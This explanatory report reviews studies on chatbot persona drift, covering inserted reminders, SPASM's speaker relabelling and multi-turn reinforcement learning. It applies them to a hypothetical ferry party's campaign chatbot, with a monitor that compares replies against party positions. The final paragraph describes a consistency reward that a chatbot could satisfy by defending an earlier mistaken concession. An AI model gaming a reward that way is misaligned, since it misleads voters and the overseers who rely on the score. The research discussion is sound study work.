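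The 87% figure covers only the decline after the second rating, when the interventions could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections and 19.9 without any intervention, so the decline was about 61% smaller. The model that wrote the corrections also received ratings on the same 18 symptoms used to measure success, so its corrections could target the score directly. A falling score may also reflect a change of subject rather than a change in persona, for example when a student stops mentioning lost homework.

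For the ferry chatbot, a specific correction looks more promising than repeating the whole persona description. A monitor could detect that the last answer accepted a 30-year lease, then insert a reminder that the party opposes private leases. Repeating the full description might bring back "Our water, our boats" without correcting the concession. But the monitor would have to compare each reply with a list of the party's positions, because scoring style alone would miss the concession.

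Ding and colleagues inserted a single passage of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without preferences, then gave an example of a short answer in the required format. This brought almost all the models close to the top of the scale. On new formatting tasks, though, an insertion that did not mention the persona worked just as well, so part of the benefit may come from any interruption that resets the style of the conversation. The party could not use the same wording, because it would tell the chatbot to give up the preferences that fine-tuning was meant to teach. The party would have to test a version that restated its positions instead.

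Luo and Laban address a different cause of drift in SPASM, their system for generating conversations between two models. A model normally sees its own messages labelled as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's. When two models share one transcript, the same labels can't be right for both, and a model may start to write as its partner. SPASM stores each speaker's name and, before every reply, relabels the history as "self" and "partner" from the replying model's point of view.

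Human annotators found this confusion of roles in 9–82% of ordinary conversations, depending on the pair of models, and in none of the relabelled ones. Relabelling reduced average drift only slightly on Luo and Laban's measure, by 0.006 to 0.042 in conversations of up to 20 messages. The reduction was statistically reliable in eight of nine comparisons. The measure relies on embeddings, so it does not show whether a model kept the same stance.

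When a chatbot talks to one voter, the labels showing who said what are usually correct, so SPASM would help the ferry party mainly if the party rehearsed with simulated voters. In those rehearsals, without SPASM's relabelling, the chatbot might start complaining about the ferries' losses as though it were the voter, and staff could mistake this for a weakness in the fine-tuning.

Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to keep its persona by scoring its consistency over several turns and using the scores as rewards. Leins and colleagues report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, which is not directly comparable with their own 87% because the measures and conversations differ. Unlike a reminder, this training changes the weights, so the party would train the model only once and would not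 have to interrupt every long conversation. But it requires access to the weights, which developers of closed models may not offer.

The reminder experiment used simulated students, and Luo and Laban's personas were people seeking everyday advice, such as on legal or family problems. Neither study shows that a remedy would preserve a party's positions, and the 55% for reinforcement learning does not measure political stance. The prompts used to test activation capping come from a collection that includes political extremists, but the aim was to suppress the persona. The officials imitated by Merrill and Srivastava's fine-tuned models are closer to the ferry party's case, although they were individuals who did not have to represent a party line.

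To use reinforcement learning, the staff would have to choose what counts as consistent. If the reward were based on agreement with the chatbot's earlier answers, a chatbot that had accepted a lease in its third reply would score higher by defending it for the rest of the conversation. A reward based on the party's programme would instead favour correcting the mistake.
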